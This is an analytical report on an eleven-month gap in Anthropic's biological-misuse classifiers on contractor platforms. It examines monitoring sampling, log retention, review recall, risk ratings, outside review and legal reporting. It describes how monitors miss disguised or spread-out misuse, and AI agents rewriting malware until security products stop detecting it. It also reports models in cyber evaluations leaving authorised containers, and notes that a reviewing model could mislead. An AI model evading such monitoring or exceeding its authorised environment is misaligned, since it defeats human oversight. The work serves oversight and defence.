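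The cyber cases show more clearly how a series of requests can reveal misuse. A suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software and retested it until none detected it. Any developer might ask to modify a program, but few honest ones would repeat that cycle. In another case, criminals stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. In the provider's logs, those attacks would have looked like the company's own activity.

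Investigators also now find it harder to judge who is behind an account. They used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group, but Anthropic says this no longer works because one person with AI can now run operations that until recently took a skilled team.

Readers can't tell from the report how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. The report also lists only detected operations, so it gives little information about the ones Anthropic missed.

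### The effect of sampling

Reading every request costs money, so developers often read only a sample. If a monitor picks each request at random with probability s, the chance that it picks at least one of a person's n requests is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 50 requests, the monitor would need to sample almost 6% of all traffic.

Even then, the monitor might check only one question out of 50, and that one could well be harmless. A developer could instead pick 6% of accounts at random and read everything they send. This would show the whole pattern for those accounts, but the developer would have a 94% chance of missing any particular weapon-maker. It would probably be better to scan all traffic using little compute, then read the full history of any account that looks suspicious.

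Long agent runs are more likely to be sampled at least once. At 0.2%, one of the rates Anthropic uses for internal traffic, the chance is about 86% for an agent that makes 1,000 requests. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at that rate, yet Anthropic's monitoring isn't known to have flagged them. If the runs were that long and were being sampled at the time, the sample probably included some of the activity. The monitor may not have flagged it because a single step from a real attack can look the same as one from a simulated attack.

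Filtering can also discard a real warning after the monitor has raised it. thezvi reports that the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real ones. He would worry less if the losses were random, because a persistent problem would eventually get through. If the filter consistently discards one kind of misuse, researchers may never see it.

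Anthropic's internal monitoring also skips steps in which an agent uses no tools, on the assumption that such steps can't do harm. Skipping them is reasonable when checking for actions such as deleting files, but would be a serious omission in a search for weapons help, where the model's text is itself the source of harm.

### How long to keep the logs

A developer can search only the conversations it has kept. Anthropic could review eleven months of contractor traffic because it still had the transcripts, which it was presumably collecting to train models. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have searched only about one-eleventh of the traffic, or roughly 12 million exchanges.

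Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. The live classifiers still check this traffic, but the developer can't search it afterwards. If a fault like the one involving the contractor platforms' flag affected such a customer, the developer could never find out what had happened.

Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models in June 2026. It now keeps requests and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers Mythos-class models, including Fable 5 (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Zero retention continues for other models. But apart from one case of copying, all the misuse in the September threat report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so an attacker with a zero-retention account on one of those would still leave no stored traffic to search.

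Thirty days of stored traffic is enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts, but if someone asked one question a week for six months, a reviewer would never see more than four or five of the questions at once. A developer could keep a short summary or a risk score for each account after deleting the text. This would preserve some of the pattern, but reviewers could use a summary to answer only the questions its designers anticipated. After the contractor gap, Anthropic had a new question about old conversations and needed the original text to answer it.

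### The privacy cost

Customers have good reasons to object to longer storage. Stored conversations can contain legal advice, medical information, unreleased financial results or a company's source code. Thieves can steal them, courts can demand them, and the developer's employees can read them without a good reason. Some regulated companies also have rules about who may see certain information, and may need to change contracts and notify their own customers before another firm can hold it.

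To limit these risks, Anthropic blocks all its staff from reading the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

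This didn't satisfy everyone, and ai.rud.is predicted that heavily regulated customers would start to leave. Anthropic has since announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of weapons work, cyberattacks and stolen credentials. Warnings will go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will need to read anything.

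The plan suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to catch the culprit as much as Anthropic does. It works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to that customer. An attacker who spreads a project across several companies' accounts may also be harder to spot if each company reviews only its own warnings.

Anthropic expects to make the system broadly available in the autumn of 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic has therefore suspended the retention requirement for some customers, although it had called that requirement necessary for detecting serious misuse of these models. It presumably judged that large, well-known companies posed less risk than the public, but those companies' keys are also valuable to thieves.

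OpenAI is testing another approach, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while preserving zero retention. If it works, it could catch some of the slow projects that a classifier misses when it reads one exchange at a time, with much less loss of privacy.

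But a signal can record only what the system was designed to detect at the time. If OpenAI later discovered that the system had missed some kind of misuse, it would have no conversations to search again. Under Anthropic's plan, the conversations could be searched again, but only if the customer still had them in storage and agreed to the search.

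## What does a review that finds no misuse show?

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the contractor gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also cites its retrospective review, in which staff read 92 of the flagged transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. That result is reassuring only if the review would probably have found any misuse that occurred.

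### How many cases could the review have missed?

Suppose that contractors misused the model k times, and that the review had the same chance, r, of catching each case, independently of the others. The chance that it caught none is then (1 − r)ᵏ. If this chance is below 5%, it is hard to believe that there were so many cases and that all of them escaped. The largest number of cases still compatible with finding none, at this 95% level, is

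k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

rounded down to a whole number. (This calculation and those that follow are simple arithmetic on reported counts and assumed values, not Anthropic's estimates.) The answer is 1 case if r is 0.9, 4 if r is 0.5, and 28 if r is 0.1.

Here r is the recall of the whole review, meaning the share of misuse that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged and a person then read and recognised. If Sonnet 5 flagged 80% of misuse, and staff read every flagged transcript and recognised 70% of the misuse in them, r would be 0.56. It would be lower if staff read only some of the flagged transcripts.

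The limits also hold only if none of the transcripts that staff read contained real misuse. Staff found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but did not class them as clearly concerning. If one of those was real misuse, the limit at r = 0.5 would rise from four cases to seven.

The Next Web, thezvi and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) give no recall figure for the review, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic measured one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assess a different part of the August report. The review's recall wasn't necessarily high. A filter in Anthropic's internal monitoring removed most of the real warnings in two cases, so recall below 0.5 is possible, although that filter does a different job.

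Anthropic's conclusion could be right even if its review had poor recall, because very few people want to make a biological weapon. If one person in a million wants to, the chance that the contractors included at least one such person was about 5%, and if one in 100,000 wants to, it was 39%. The table shows how much a review that finds no misuse should lower those chances, assuming that any contractor who wanted to make a weapon asked Claude for help.

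| Recall of the review | Most cases compatible with finding none | Chance of an undetected weapon-seeker, if 5% before the review | The same, if 39% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 4.4% | 36% |

A reader who put the chance of misuse at 5% before the review can call it unlikely whatever the review's recall, but mostly because people who would misuse the model are rare. If the starting estimate was 39%, the reader needs to know the recall before calling misuse unlikely.

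### Why misses come in groups

The formula treats the cases as independent, but the cases a classifier misses tend to have something in common. Suppose there were ten cases and r was 0.5. If the misses were independent, all ten would escape about once in 1,000 reviews. If the same disguise hid all ten, and Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of detecting it, all ten would escape half the time. A hundred cases hidden by that disguise would escape just as often, so finding nothing would put no upper limit on the number of cases.

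Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five case studies from Anthropic's September threat report, in which people using Claude for worrying biology research got around regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their work. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't be certain that any of them intended harm. One wanted help with a grant application for research on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity.

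Sometimes the main warning sign is who sent a request. *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (The Western Journal, 2026) describes a request that presented research on making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous as civilian work but came from a military research facility. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic had started with who the users were, but Sonnet 5 started with what the contractors had written and would have been unlikely to flag a well-worded scientific question.

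A review might catch nearly every openly harmful request but very few disguised ones. Its average recall would then be a poor measure of how well it finds the people who take the most care to avoid detection. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that people don't announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". Some requests come close, though, and the same article reports that someone tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from Google's Gemini.

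A review can also miss several cases at once because nobody searched where they were. Anthropic initially missed the fourth intrusion from its cyber evaluations this way. This mistake is less likely in the contractor review, which covered every message that people sent during the affected period.

### Measuring recall with planted transcripts

A developer can estimate r for the whole review by planting realistic examples of misuse among the contractors' transcripts before the search. Biosecurity specialists would write the examples and format them like the real transcripts. Nothing given to Sonnet 5 or the staff would show which transcripts were planted. The estimate would be the share of planted examples that staff identified at the end.

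Catching every planted transcript is stronger evidence of high recall when more were planted. If the review caught all n planted transcripts, the lowest recall compatible with that result at the 95% level would be 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 0.74 for 10 transcripts and about 0.9 for 30.

The planted cases should vary as real ones do. Some should be open requests, some should look like ordinary research, some should be spread over several conversations, and some should imitate a red-teamer's assignment. The developer should publish a separate detection rate for each kind, because easy cases can push up the average. The results would still somewhat overstate how well the review works, since the specialists can plant only the disguises they have thought of.

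Anthropic could run a rougher test with data it already had. Some contractors were supposed to ask for dangerous biology, so Anthropic could check what share of their successful attempts Sonnet 5 flagged. In 2025, Anthropic planned to test its offline monitoring similarly, by running it on the bounty hunters' traffic to see how well it detected people getting past the classifiers.

The wider search for cyber intrusions was in effect a small test of this kind. It found all four intrusions that Anthropic already knew about, but that result is compatible with recall as low as 0.47.

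### The red-teaming transcripts nobody read

Sampling adds another source of doubt for the red-teamers. Sonnet 5 flagged about 378 of their transcripts, and staff read 30 chosen at random. If a fraction p of the 378 were misuse, the chance of finding none in the sample would be roughly (1 − p)³⁰. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%, so some 36 of the transcripts could have been misuse. (The exact limit is 34, because 30 is a sizeable share of such a small group.)

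This limit holds only if the readers would have recognised misuse when they saw it, which is especially difficult with red-teamers because misuse can easily pass for their normal work.

An attacker who asked for help repeatedly would have been easier to find. If one red-teamer had written ten of the 378 transcripts, the chance that staff read at least one of them would have been about 57%. But staff would also have had to notice that something was wrong and look up that person's other transcripts. The limit of 36 applies to transcripts rather than people, so a single contractor could have written all of them.

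Reading the remaining 348 would have removed this doubt. At ten minutes each, that would take about 58 hours, which is little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. There is no such sampling doubt about the 62 flagged transcripts from outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams, because staff read them all. For the 757 from Anthropic's own teams, there is no sample from which to calculate a limit.

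### Short conversations, busy contractors

Anthropic's point about short conversations is less reassuring because contractors had about 2,660 exchanges each, on average. Someone could ask 50 questions about a weapon in ten conversations of five questions each, and those questions would make up less than 2% of an average contractor's use.

To rule this out, the review would have had to group conversations by person, and none of the accounts mentions doing so. It would help to know how many people wrote the 62 transcripts and the largest number that came from any one of them. A sustained project would look less likely if 62 people had each written one than if a single person had written 20.

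Spreading a project over many conversations also gives the review more chances to catch the attacker. If Sonnet 5 had a 30% chance of flagging each of ten conversations, independently, it would have about a 97% chance of flagging at least one. The real figure would be lower, since someone who hides their purpose well in one conversation will probably do so in the others. Even so, a review that often misses misuse in a single conversation may be fairly good at finding people who misuse the model repeatedly.

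### Could one answer be enough?

Anthropic's argument about short conversations also depends on its view that a novice needs weeks of help. In its 2025 safeguards report, it reasoned that someone with weeks or months to spend on a weapon is "far more likely to benefit from sustained and iterative advice". It therefore provisionally left shorter interactions out of its main analysis.

thezvi agrees that sustained use is probably riskier, but he thinks one conversation could still provide a lot of help. Someone making a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, or bottlenecks, and a single answer could remove one. He also disagrees with an argument in the August report that a single interaction is unlikely to help much because the models have poor strategic judgement. The person may already have a sound strategy and lack only a technique or a fact.

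This objection matters most when a skilled person is held back by a single step. In an invented example, a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A skilled person has a 90% chance at nine of them but only a 5% chance at the tenth, so the whole project has about a 2% chance. If one answer raises the chance at that last step to 90%, the project's chance rises to about 35%. A novice with a 50% chance at every step starts at about 0.1%, and raising one step to 90% brings the project's chance to less than 0.2%.

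A defender of Anthropic's view could reply that a novice has many bottlenecks and won't discover some of them until an experiment fails. People with only one bottleneck left are much rarer and more likely to have colleagues or scientific papers that could supply the answer. Anthropic's trial of weapons planning offers some support for this, since even the participants who used Claude without its safeguards wrote plans with critical failures.

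This reply works well for novices but less well for contractors who already knew some biology, as those hired to rate biology answers probably did. The review would also be less likely to find a skilled person who asked one question than a novice who asked 50. With a 30% chance of flagging each conversation, Sonnet 5 would miss a single one 70% of the time. If thezvi is right, the short conversations and the empty search are both less reassuring.

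The answer also depends on which models the contractors used. According to The Western Journal, Anthropic says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" for giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models. If contractors used only models of that strength, thezvi's objection is weaker for the part of the gap that fell in 2025, because a weapon-maker with one bottleneck left would be a sophisticated user.

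The early months of 2026 are harder to judge. Clubic reports that contractors on these platforms rated answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but doesn't say when they started. Anthropic released both models in June, about two months after the gap closed, so contractors could have been using early versions while the classifiers were still off. If so, some may have received unfiltered answers from models that Anthropic can't confidently say are too weak to help an expert.

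## How is the remaining risk rated after a repair, and who checks it?

To judge whether its models are safe enough to keep running, Anthropic has to estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards and repairs. Its policy requires such an estimate in every Risk Report. A search of past activity isn't enough, because even with perfect recall it would only show what contractors had already done.

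### A sum over access paths

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the August report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment. A simple model is enough to show how a gap affects the estimate. For each access path i, let aᵢ be the chance that at least one dangerous person has access in a given year. Let tᵢ be the chance that such a person tries to get help with a weapon, and hᵢ the chance that someone who tries gets decisive help, without which the attack would fail. The yearly risk is then roughly

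R = a₁t₁h₁ + a₂t₂h₂ + a₃t₃h₃ + …

with one term for each path. (Adding the terms works as long as they are small.) Vetting people lowers a, the fear of getting caught lowers t, and a classifier lowers h. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Access path | Dangerous person has access | Tries | Gets decisive help | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public apps and API, classifiers on | 100% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
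| Exempted customers | 2% | 10% | 2% | 0.004% |
| Contractor platforms, classifiers off | 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.02% |

A developer that listed only the first two paths would estimate its risk at 0.009% a year, when the true figure was 0.029%. If the contractors had a stronger model that gave decisive help 20% of the time, the true figure would rise to about 0.21%, but the developer would still report 0.009% because its estimate counts only the paths it listed.

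The omission also misdirects effort. If the developer halved the chance of someone getting decisive help through the public apps, its stated risk would fall by 28%, but the true risk would fall by only 9%.

The August report similarly breaks misalignment risk down into the probability of a problem, the harm it would do and the share of that harm left unmitigated. thezvi calls formulas like these accounting identities, which are true by definition but hard to use when nobody can measure the terms. That's a fair objection to any total they produce, because nobody knows, for example, what share of dangerous contractors would have asked Claude for help. But a reader can ask for the list of paths, and whether each safeguard is running on each of them, without knowing any of the probabilities.

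### Why the rating stayed up after the repair

Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons by one step, from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in its August report. It also rated the current risk as low, about four months after the gap had closed.

In the example, repairing the gap by switching on the contractors' classifiers would cut their term from 0.02% to 0.0001% and bring the total back to about 0.009%. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also wrote that the discovery had shown "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The sum therefore needs another term for gaps that nobody has found.

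Suppose the developer used to think there was a 10% chance of a hidden gap as bad as this one, and now thinks the chance is 50%. Its estimate before the discovery should have been 0.009% plus 10% of 0.02%, or 0.011%. After the repair, it should be 0.009% plus 50% of 0.02%, or 0.019%. The estimate went up even though the repair reduced the risk, because the developer had underestimated the chance of hidden gaps.

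Anthropic has released several stronger models since February, which could also have kept the rating up. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi says how much of the August rating is due to those models.

### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic's risk ratings have no numerical boundaries that a reader could check them against. thezvi says he knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and calls the resulting conclusion "kind of vibey". In the example, the contractor gap roughly tripled the risk. If each rating covered a tenfold range, a tripling would raise the rating only about half the time, depending on where in the range the risk started.

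The August report does give numbers for novel weapons. According to thezvi, it treats a chance of 1 in 50 per decade as the high end and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. The report also gives a range for each step (an attempt, a success and a release). Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 per attacker, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500, which would match the overall estimates if there were about ten potential attackers. The number ten is only inferred from this arithmetic, and thezvi asks how many attackers Anthropic has in mind.

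Anthropic rated this risk as low in February, and ai.rud.is lists only misalignment and known weapons among the ratings that later rose. So "low" has to cover estimates that differ by a factor of 400. thezvi thinks the top of that range is far from reassuring, and the report's figures support him. Anthropic says a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would still be tens of billions.

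The rating also depends on which kind of risk it describes. The February report distinguishes marginal risk, which Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If an attacker could have got equally good answers from a freely available model, the contractor gap added little marginal risk. It would still count in full towards absolute risk, because in that scenario every developer would have the same gap. The current policy calls for the absolute figure for each threat, so Anthropic can't lower this rating by pointing to weaker safeguards elsewhere.

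### Should one gap have moved the rating further?

The main argument for a bigger change is how long the gap lasted. If gaps open at a steady rate, the average number open at any time is that rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. If one opened every year and lasted 11 months, an average of 0.92 gaps would be open, and the chance of at least one being open at any given moment would be 1 − e^(−0.92), or about 60%. If each lasted one month, the chance would be about 8%.

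One gap is weak evidence of how long gaps usually last. If an open gap has the same chance of being discovered every month, a single 11-month case is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of anywhere from three months to more than 30 years. Counting only discovered gaps also makes the average seem shorter than it is, because the longest-lasting ones may still be open. The stolen key and the cyber evaluations showed that this was not an isolated fault.

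One reason to rate the risk lower is that a hidden gap does harm only if a dangerous person happens to find it, and few such people exist. Anthropic's search of the transcripts also found no clearly concerning misuse, though the strength of that evidence depends on the search's recall (the share of actual misuse it would catch), which nobody has published. thezvi, who usually judges Anthropic more harshly than it judges itself, thinks "low, but not negligible" is a reasonable rating for biological risk for now. He also thinks Anthropic is right to worry most about similar mistakes elsewhere.

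Raising the rating one step seems defensible. The confidence expressed in February is harder to defend, because nobody had checked that the classifiers were running on every path. The new rating would be more useful if Anthropic published its estimate of the chance that another gap is open, because readers could then judge that estimate against later discoveries.

### The misalignment rating is a separate matter

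Most press coverage of the August report led with a different rating, for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the risk that an AI system does serious damage on its own initiative. That rating also rose from very low to low, so the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of the incidents in its cyber evaluations. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty, after senior staff had argued for both ratings.

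thezvi finds that hard to accept. One of the report's supporting claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and he points out that the whole can't be lower than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk medium.

Repairing the contractors' flag does not lower the misalignment rating, because the flag affected what people could get out of a model. thezvi does link the two, saying that the correction to February's report makes further errors in Anthropic's assessments more likely.

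### What Anthropic's own policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place and how well they work, and analyse the remaining risk. It must also cover noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the practices described in the previous report, and explain what they mean for the level of risk.

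A gap that left 133 million exchanges without classifiers is almost certainly noteworthy, so Anthropic's policy effectively required the company to disclose it. Anthropic had plenty of time, because the policy allows such disclosures to wait until the next report. The August report came out just within the six-month limit, and the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect feedback from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. Next, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. At least 200 employees see an unredacted copy and can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until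 July, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to that copy.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and has redactions that prevent readers of the public version from judging its conclusions. Neither condition concerns biological weapons, so a model could greatly help someone make a known pathogen, on an access path with no classifiers, without the policy requiring outside review.

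When a full review happens, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and the Trust has to approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish their disagreements with the report and complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details.

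About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people without finding out whether it described the safeguards accurately.

### The Trust's unused power

Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to make Anthropic commission an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's policy page. The Trust had not done so for the August report. thezvi says that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time.

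The Trust could limit such a request to the section on known weapons. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's systems could check that section, including how the company searched the transcripts and which access paths it now counts. The review could be private if the details were too sensitive to publish. The Trust's silence here probably isn't general policy, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes the Trust's closing commentary on the company.

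### What METR has reviewed

Outsiders have reviewed other parts of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed misalignment risk as practice for later obligations. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the February report's section on automated AI research. The first assessed the section as METR received it, and the second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR recommends that readers use the first. For the second, Anthropic shared evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists this evidence as an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and details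 of a staff survey. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report.

That is much closer to a real check than reading the published document. An outsider with comparable access to the section on known weapons might have asked for evidence that the classifiers were running everywhere, which could have revealed the gap on the contractor platforms months earlier.

METR's next review, published by Jurkovic and colleagues on 20 October 2026, was more limited. It assessed the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, a right it would not have under the policy's full procedure. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic reviewed the text. METR expects different terms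 for future work, now that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators deeper access.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. This is some support for the misalignment rating. It has no bearing on the rating for known weapons, which METR did not review.

No outside review of that rating appears to have come out since August, and Anthropic has not published another Risk Report. The closest is MCNAIR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1, but the finding discussed there concerns novel weapons and a later model. The part of the August report with the largest known safeguard gap has therefore had the least outside scrutiny.

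### Claude as a reviewer

The copy of Mythos 5 that reviewed a draft of the August report had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to the report's contents list, the review appears in the misalignment section, so it does not check the contractor gap either.

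The model's output first noted the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess Anthropic's claims about Claude models. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Its other two criticisms concerned the faulty training-data filters and the redacted incident. Anthropic published all three criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time.

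Having Mythos 5 review the evidence adds to the conflict of interest in a company assessing its own work. If the model had a hidden tendency to mislead people, it might do so in its review of the evidence for such tendencies. Even an honest model may share blind spots with the Claude models that Anthropic uses to monitor its systems. The published criticisms suggest that Mythos 5 wasn't simply flattering the company, but it may still have missed or withheld something worse.

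The same conflict would matter less for a question like whether every access path runs the biological classifiers, because engineers can check the answer by sending test requests, without having to trust the model that gave it.

### Questions from Congress

Congressman Greg Casar, acting outside Anthropic's own arrangements, wrote to the company on 10 August 2026 to ask about the incidents in its cyber evaluations. Anthropic replied two weeks later. On 2 September, his office published a second letter that called the reply "insufficient". The letter says that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

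He sent his first letter four days before Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap, so he couldn't have asked about it then. A single member of Congress also can't force a company to answer; that normally takes a committee subpoena.

Such letters can still put a company's explanation on record for others to test. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, includes a letter to Congress in a list of complaints relayed by thezvi. In the letter, Anthropic blamed the cyber incidents on misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says that Anthropic later walked this back. By then, the company's own experiments had shown that the open internet connection wasn't the whole explanation.

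### Does the law require a report when nobody is known to be hurt?

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and separate documents cover the company's legal duties. One is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) lists beside the policy on its transparency page. Calvin complains that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, it might not have covered the contractor platforms, whose traffic Anthropic's systems treated as internal.

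California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, was in force when the gap came to light. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident it defines require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The gap fits none of these, because it came from a misapplied flag that switched off a classifier and it has no known victim.

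SB 53 might still make it risky to stay silent for long. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exception would probably cover Anthropic's February report, since the company seems to have believed what it wrote. It would give much less protection to a developer that found a gap and kept claiming that its classifiers covered all traffic.

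New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, too late to apply to this case. The version the state legislature passed in 2025 would have covered a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might well have covered the contractor gap. The final law largely follows California's narrower approach, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

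The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed, likewise ties most reports of serious incidents to actual harm. Its reporting rules also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, so the stolen key is more likely to qualify than the missing classifiers. Even without harm, a developer must update the safety report it files with the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think its argument that the risk is acceptable no longer holds. Eleven months without a main safeguard could require an update, especially if the developer had cited the safeguard in that argument. The developer would send the update to the AI Office but wouldn't have to tell the public about the gap.

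## How can such gaps be prevented or found sooner?

Developers can make safeguard gaps less likely and can check for them often enough to find them quickly. Speed matters because a lot of traffic can pass through a gap. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a check that found their gap within a day would have kept more than 99% of the 133 million exchanges from running without biological classifiers. With a check every three months, about 36 million could still have run without them.

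### Classifiers that a request can't skip

The contractors' traffic lost its classifiers because of a flag that someone could apply too widely. A safer design would put the classifier on the only route to the model. The server running the model would accept a request only if it carried proof that a classifier had checked it, or an exemption that the server could look up in a central register. Requests with neither would fail, and complaints from blocked users would soon alert engineers to the missing classifier.

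The register would list the person, purpose, model and expiry date for each exemption. When an exemption expires, someone has to decide whether it is still needed, but that person may not look closely. Anthropic found this problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for too long. A manager with hundreds of exemptions to renew might also review them too hastily.

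The main drawback of this design is that the model stops answering everyone when the classifier breaks. A developer could reduce the disruption by sending requests to a weaker model that doesn't need the classifier, as Anthropic already does when a classifier on Fable 5 fires. The design would also slow research, because staff would have to request exemptions that they could previously get by setting a flag. Narrow exemptions should therefore be quick to get, or staff will ask for broad ones to avoid the wait.

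### Records that no blocking switch can turn off

The contractors' flag stopped alerts as well as blocking. To prevent this, the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that, before each request goes through, a separate service write a receipt that nobody can alter, recording the task and the version of the settings in force. For a request to a model, the receipt could also record the access path, the account and which classifiers were on. Because it is written first, the receipt would remain even if a later part of the system failed.

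A receipt doesn't need to include the conversation, so it is easier to reconcile with customers' privacy. A developer could keep receipts long after deleting the text and use them to see when a gap opened and how much traffic went through it. The developer would still need the transcripts to find out whether anyone had misused the gap.

The engineers who maintain a logging system need to be able to change it, so there will always be some way to turn it off. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal traffic, and describes them only in the unredacted Risk Report. One remedy is to require a second person to approve any such change. Anthropic already lists two-party approval among its controls on access to model weights.

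### A complete list of access paths

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to scan its systems automatically and list all the software it used. The plan didn't include a similar list of the ways people could reach a model. A developer could start one by searching its infrastructure code for every service that can call a model. For each service, the developer would record who uses it, which models it reaches, which safeguards should apply and which employee is responsible.

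A path that nobody is responsible for can easily go unchecked. Transcripts about deceptive AI got past Anthropic's training-data filters partly because teams had conflicting assumptions about who was responsible for what, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. The filters also looked for a marker, a unique string of text that identified transcripts to exclude, so they missed copies that people had made before Anthropic's team added it. A list of access paths will have similar omissions if it includes only services that someone remembered to register.

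Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't clearly close this loophole. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that people won't become significantly more dangerous by using "product surfaces" or stealing a model's weights. Only a separate threshold, for AI that can automate research, mentions internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces". A platform where contractors produce training data isn't obviously a product surface, so a developer could follow the weapons recommendation and still overlook the platform.

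Keeping the list up to date also takes work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Training environments aren't access paths, but the result shows how many faults can build up when a system grows quickly.

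### Test requests down every path

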